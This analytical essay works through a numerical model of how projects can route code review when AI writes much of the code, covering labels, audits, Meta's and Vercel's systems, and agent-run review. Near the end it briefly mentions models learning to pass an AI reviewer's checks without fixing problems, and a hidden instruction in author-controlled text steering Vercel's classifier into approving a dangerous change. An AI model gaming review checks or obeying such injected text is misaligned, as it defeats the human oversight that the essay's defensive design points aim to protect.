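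In the model, this policy reduces recall to zero, so maintainers can't use labels. But they also avoid the loss from adverse selection, and they may be able to route by something better. With any routing method, they catch 30 + 30s defects, where s is the share of all defects in the 500 changes they review closely. Perfect labels give an s of 67%, and labels on 200 typical AI changes give 54%. Any ranking that puts more than 54% of the defects in its top half therefore catches more defects than those partial labels.

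Meta has a machine-learning risk score that might pass this test. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score predicts which changes will cause production incidents. In the paper's example of tuning, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a score worked that well on the defects in this model, the 100 highest-scoring changes would contain 45 of them. The other 400 close reviews, of changes chosen at random, would cover another 13.3, and the maintainers would catch 53.3 defects in total, more than with perfect labels. But incidents are rarer than ordinary defects and may be easier or harder to predict, and few projects have as much data as Meta to train on.

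Vercel, a smaller company, also had encouraging results. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that sorts changes by what they touch. Changes to payments, security or infrastructure are high-risk and need a human reviewer, while styling, documentation and similar changes can merge without one. Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the two groups may differ. The difference in reverts could also easily be luck, since the reviewed group's rate would predict only about 2.6 reverts among the 671. The result suggests that skipping review did little damage, but it doesn't show that skipping was safer than reviewing.

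The size of a change, the obvious alternative to authorship for routing review, can be a misleading guide to risk. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes how Rewind, a company that backs up customers' data, decides which changes an AI reviewer may approve alone. In North's example, a 12-line database update could lock a table of 50 million rows, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be nearly harmless.

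Content-based routing can fail too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a risky change misclassified as low-risk could bypass the strict review it needs, and suggests a separate check on routing decisions. In Vercel's incident, the classifier correctly marked a faulty change as high-risk, but the human reviewer still approved it.

Reputation is hardest to use for newcomers, who have no record in the project. Yang and colleagues describe one response, a system called Vouch that requires existing participants to endorse newcomers before they can contribute. But the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed cared less about a newcomer's profile than about their conduct. Only 23.4% rated an active GitHub profile as highly influential, compared with 81.2% for evidence of testing and 82.4% for a professional response to feedback. A maintainer can check the testing evidence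 before starting a review, but has to spend time giving feedback before seeing how someone responds to it.

### Recording authorship as the code is written

Automatic records don't depend on a contributor's memory or honesty. In the model, if tools recorded 90% of AI-made changes, the maintainers would catch 49.1 defects, close to the 50 they would catch with perfect labels.

A detailed record could be more useful than a perfect yes-or-no label. Suppose the maintainers could tell from session logs which 300 AI-made changes nobody had checked. They could closely review those, along with 200 of the human changes, which are riskier than the careful AI ones. The closely reviewed changes would contain 55 defects, and the maintainers would catch 52 defects. With the same contributors and only the voluntary labels, they caught 42.5.

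Meta already uses records of origin in this way. Its system, RADAR, separates changes submitted by bots from those submitted by people, then identifies the automated process behind each bot change. Many come from stored prompts called runbooks, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if, over the past 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents and people seldom reverted or rejected them.

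An AI label can lead to less human review at Meta. The company's AI reviewer can approve changes from vetted runbooks if their risk scores are in the safest 50%. The default limit is the safest 20% for other AI sources and the safest 5% for human authors. The looser limit for runbooks makes sense because a runbook repeats one narrow task, and Meta can stop it if its record deteriorates.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, which had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Much of that difference is expected because RADAR selects low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have used AI for changes in the human category. Meta's records reliably identify its bots, but they don't separate AI-written code from human-written code.

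In an open-source project, better records from cooperative contributors would raise recall, but adverse selection could remain because the people who avoid the recording tool may be the careless ones.

### Treating all unlabelled work as AI-made

A project could also assume that every unlabelled change is AI-made. The strongest argument for this is that contributors would have less reason to hide AI use, because hiding it would not get them a lighter review. Maintainers would also avoid treating a missing label as reassurance.

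In the model, however, all 1,000 changes would then need close review, and the maintainers have time for only 500. They would have to choose at random and would catch 45, which is 1.25 fewer than with 200 typical labels but 2.5 more than with labels on the careful work. This is a reasonable choice when a project knows nothing about who labels and who doesn't.

The maintainers might do better by spreading their effort evenly. If the time for 500 close and 500 light reviews were enough for 1,000 medium ones, and a medium review caught two-thirds of defects, they would catch 50, the same as with perfect labels. If a medium review caught only 60%, they would catch 45. The actual rate depends on whether reviewers find most of the problems in the first minutes of a review, which will vary between projects.

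A project shouldn't let contributors avoid close review by declaring that they used no AI, since anyone could claim that exemption. Linebender, a group of open-source projects, considers such declarations "redundant and unverifiable", so it tells contributors to leave them out unless asked.

### A minimum level of review

In the model, giving every change at least a light review helps more than having perfect labels. If the 500 changes outside close review got no review, choosing changes for close review at random would catch 30 defects, and choosing them with perfect labels would catch 40. Random choice catches 45 when those 500 changes get a light review.

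Many real projects lack that minimum. Amplifying, which tracks agents' public activity on GitHub, found that 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. The sample covered July and August 2026 and included only repositories that had at least ten stars or belonged to an organisation.

Automated review can provide part of the minimum because it doesn't depend on maintainers having time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its internal pull requests, whether a person or an AI wrote them. In the model, random allocation misses 30 defects. An AI reviewer that caught a fifth of those would raise the number of defects caught to 51, one more than with perfect labels.

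That calculation assumes people keep reviewing as carefully as before. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the AI reviewer too much, and that models may learn to get past its checks without fixing the underlying problem. If the AI reviewer led people to miss more defects than it caught, the total would fall.

### Random audits

Maintainers can check whether their labels help by closely reviewing a random sample of unlabelled changes. In the model, they already do this with their 300 spare reviews, so they only need to record the results.

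In the adverse selection case, reviewers would find about four defects in the 200 labelled changes (2%) and 21 in the 300 unlabelled ones they review closely (7%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so after one batch of 1,000 changes they would have good evidence that they were wrong to prioritise labelled changes, even without knowing who had written any of the unlabelled code. A smaller project would need several batches, especially if its defects were rare.

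If every AI-made change had a label, no close reviews would be left over to check whether the labels still work, so the project would have to set some aside. Using 50 of the 500 for a random sample of the changes that would otherwise get light review would lower the number of defects caught from 50 to 49.1, and the check is worth that small loss.

Estimating how much AI work is hidden is harder. If auditors examined 100 of the 800 unlabelled changes and could always tell who wrote them, they would expect to find 37 or 38 made by AI, and could estimate that between about 220 and 380 of the 800 were AI-made. In practice, they would have to ask contributors or look at session logs, and some people would deny using AI. If the auditors recognised only 60% of the hidden AI work, they would report that 22.5% of the unlabelled changes were AI-made instead of 37.5%. The audit is therefore better at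 showing that a lot of AI work is unlabelled than at showing that little is.

Contributors need to know that an audit isn't an accusation. If they were punished for admitting AI use during an audit, they would stop admitting it, and the estimate would soon be worthless.

### Labels that only add checks

A safer use of labels is to add checks to labelled work without taking any away from the rest. Suppose the maintainers keep their 500 random close reviews, which would include about 100 of the 200 labelled changes, and find time to closely review the other 100. They would catch 49 defects if the labelled changes were typical and 46 if they were the careful ones, up from 45 with the random reviews alone.

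The extra time might still be better spent elsewhere. If reviewers used it for another 100 random reviews, they would catch 48 defects regardless of who had labelled their work. Adding checks therefore keeps a project from doing worse than before, but labels may not be the best way to choose where those checks go. Contributors also still have a reason to hide AI use if the extra checks take up their time.

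Checks based on the type of change are easier to justify. A third of the respondents who proposed team rules to Rahman and colleagues wanted evidence matched to the risk, such as a trial run and a rollback plan for a database change. A project could ask for the same evidence whether or not the contributor used AI, which would remove the penalty for disclosing it.

Rewind has an additional check that depends on authorship. Its AI reviewer can approve a low-risk change written by an agent, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. Other rules apply whoever wrote the code. For example, a person must review changes to authentication, encryption or the rules on who can approve future changes.

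### When agents write, review and merge

At some AI companies, a label for AI-generated code does little to narrow down what to review, because most of the code would carry it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the software company Intercom, reports that agents drive more than 93% of pull requests in its two main code bases.

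At the model's defect rates, if AI made 80% of the changes, reviewers doing 500 close reviews would catch two more defects by using perfect labels than by choosing changes at random. If AI made 93% of the changes, the advantage over random choice would be 0.7 defects.

A rule that sends AI-authored changes to closer review could also target the wrong group. Intercom reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones. The people may have been working on harder tasks, but the rule would still have applied closer review to the group with fewer reverts.

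Agents can also take over the review. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that has Codex write a change, review it, request reviews from other agents and keep revising until they all approve. In such a team, knowing whether anyone independent has checked a change is more useful than knowing whether AI wrote it. Intercom labels the approvals that AI gives, so an auditor can find every change that no person reviewed.

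Requiring a person to press the merge button, as Rewind does, makes somebody accountable but doesn't ensure that they read the code. Vercel used to require a person to approve every change, but more than half of the approvals had no comment and 18% took under five minutes. A company with few human reviewers may catch more problems if they read a small sample thoroughly than if they approve everything.

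The sample has to be large to rule out rare faults. Suppose people who catch 80% of serious faults closely read 300 randomly chosen merges and find none. The true rate could still be about 1.25%, which at 1,000 merges a day would be 12 or 13 serious faults a day. Random audits can detect a general decline in quality, but a company needs other protection against a single disastrous change, such as mandatory human review of its most sensitive code.

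The agents also mustn't be able to influence which changes people read. Vercel's classifier, for instance, can't run code or edit files, and can only mark a change as low-risk or high-risk. But it reads text that the change's author controls, so a hidden instruction could cause it to approve a dangerous change. Vercel therefore removes invisible characters from the input and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. A company could also use software that its agents can't edit to pick a random sample of all merged changes for people to read, including those the classifier marked as low-risk.
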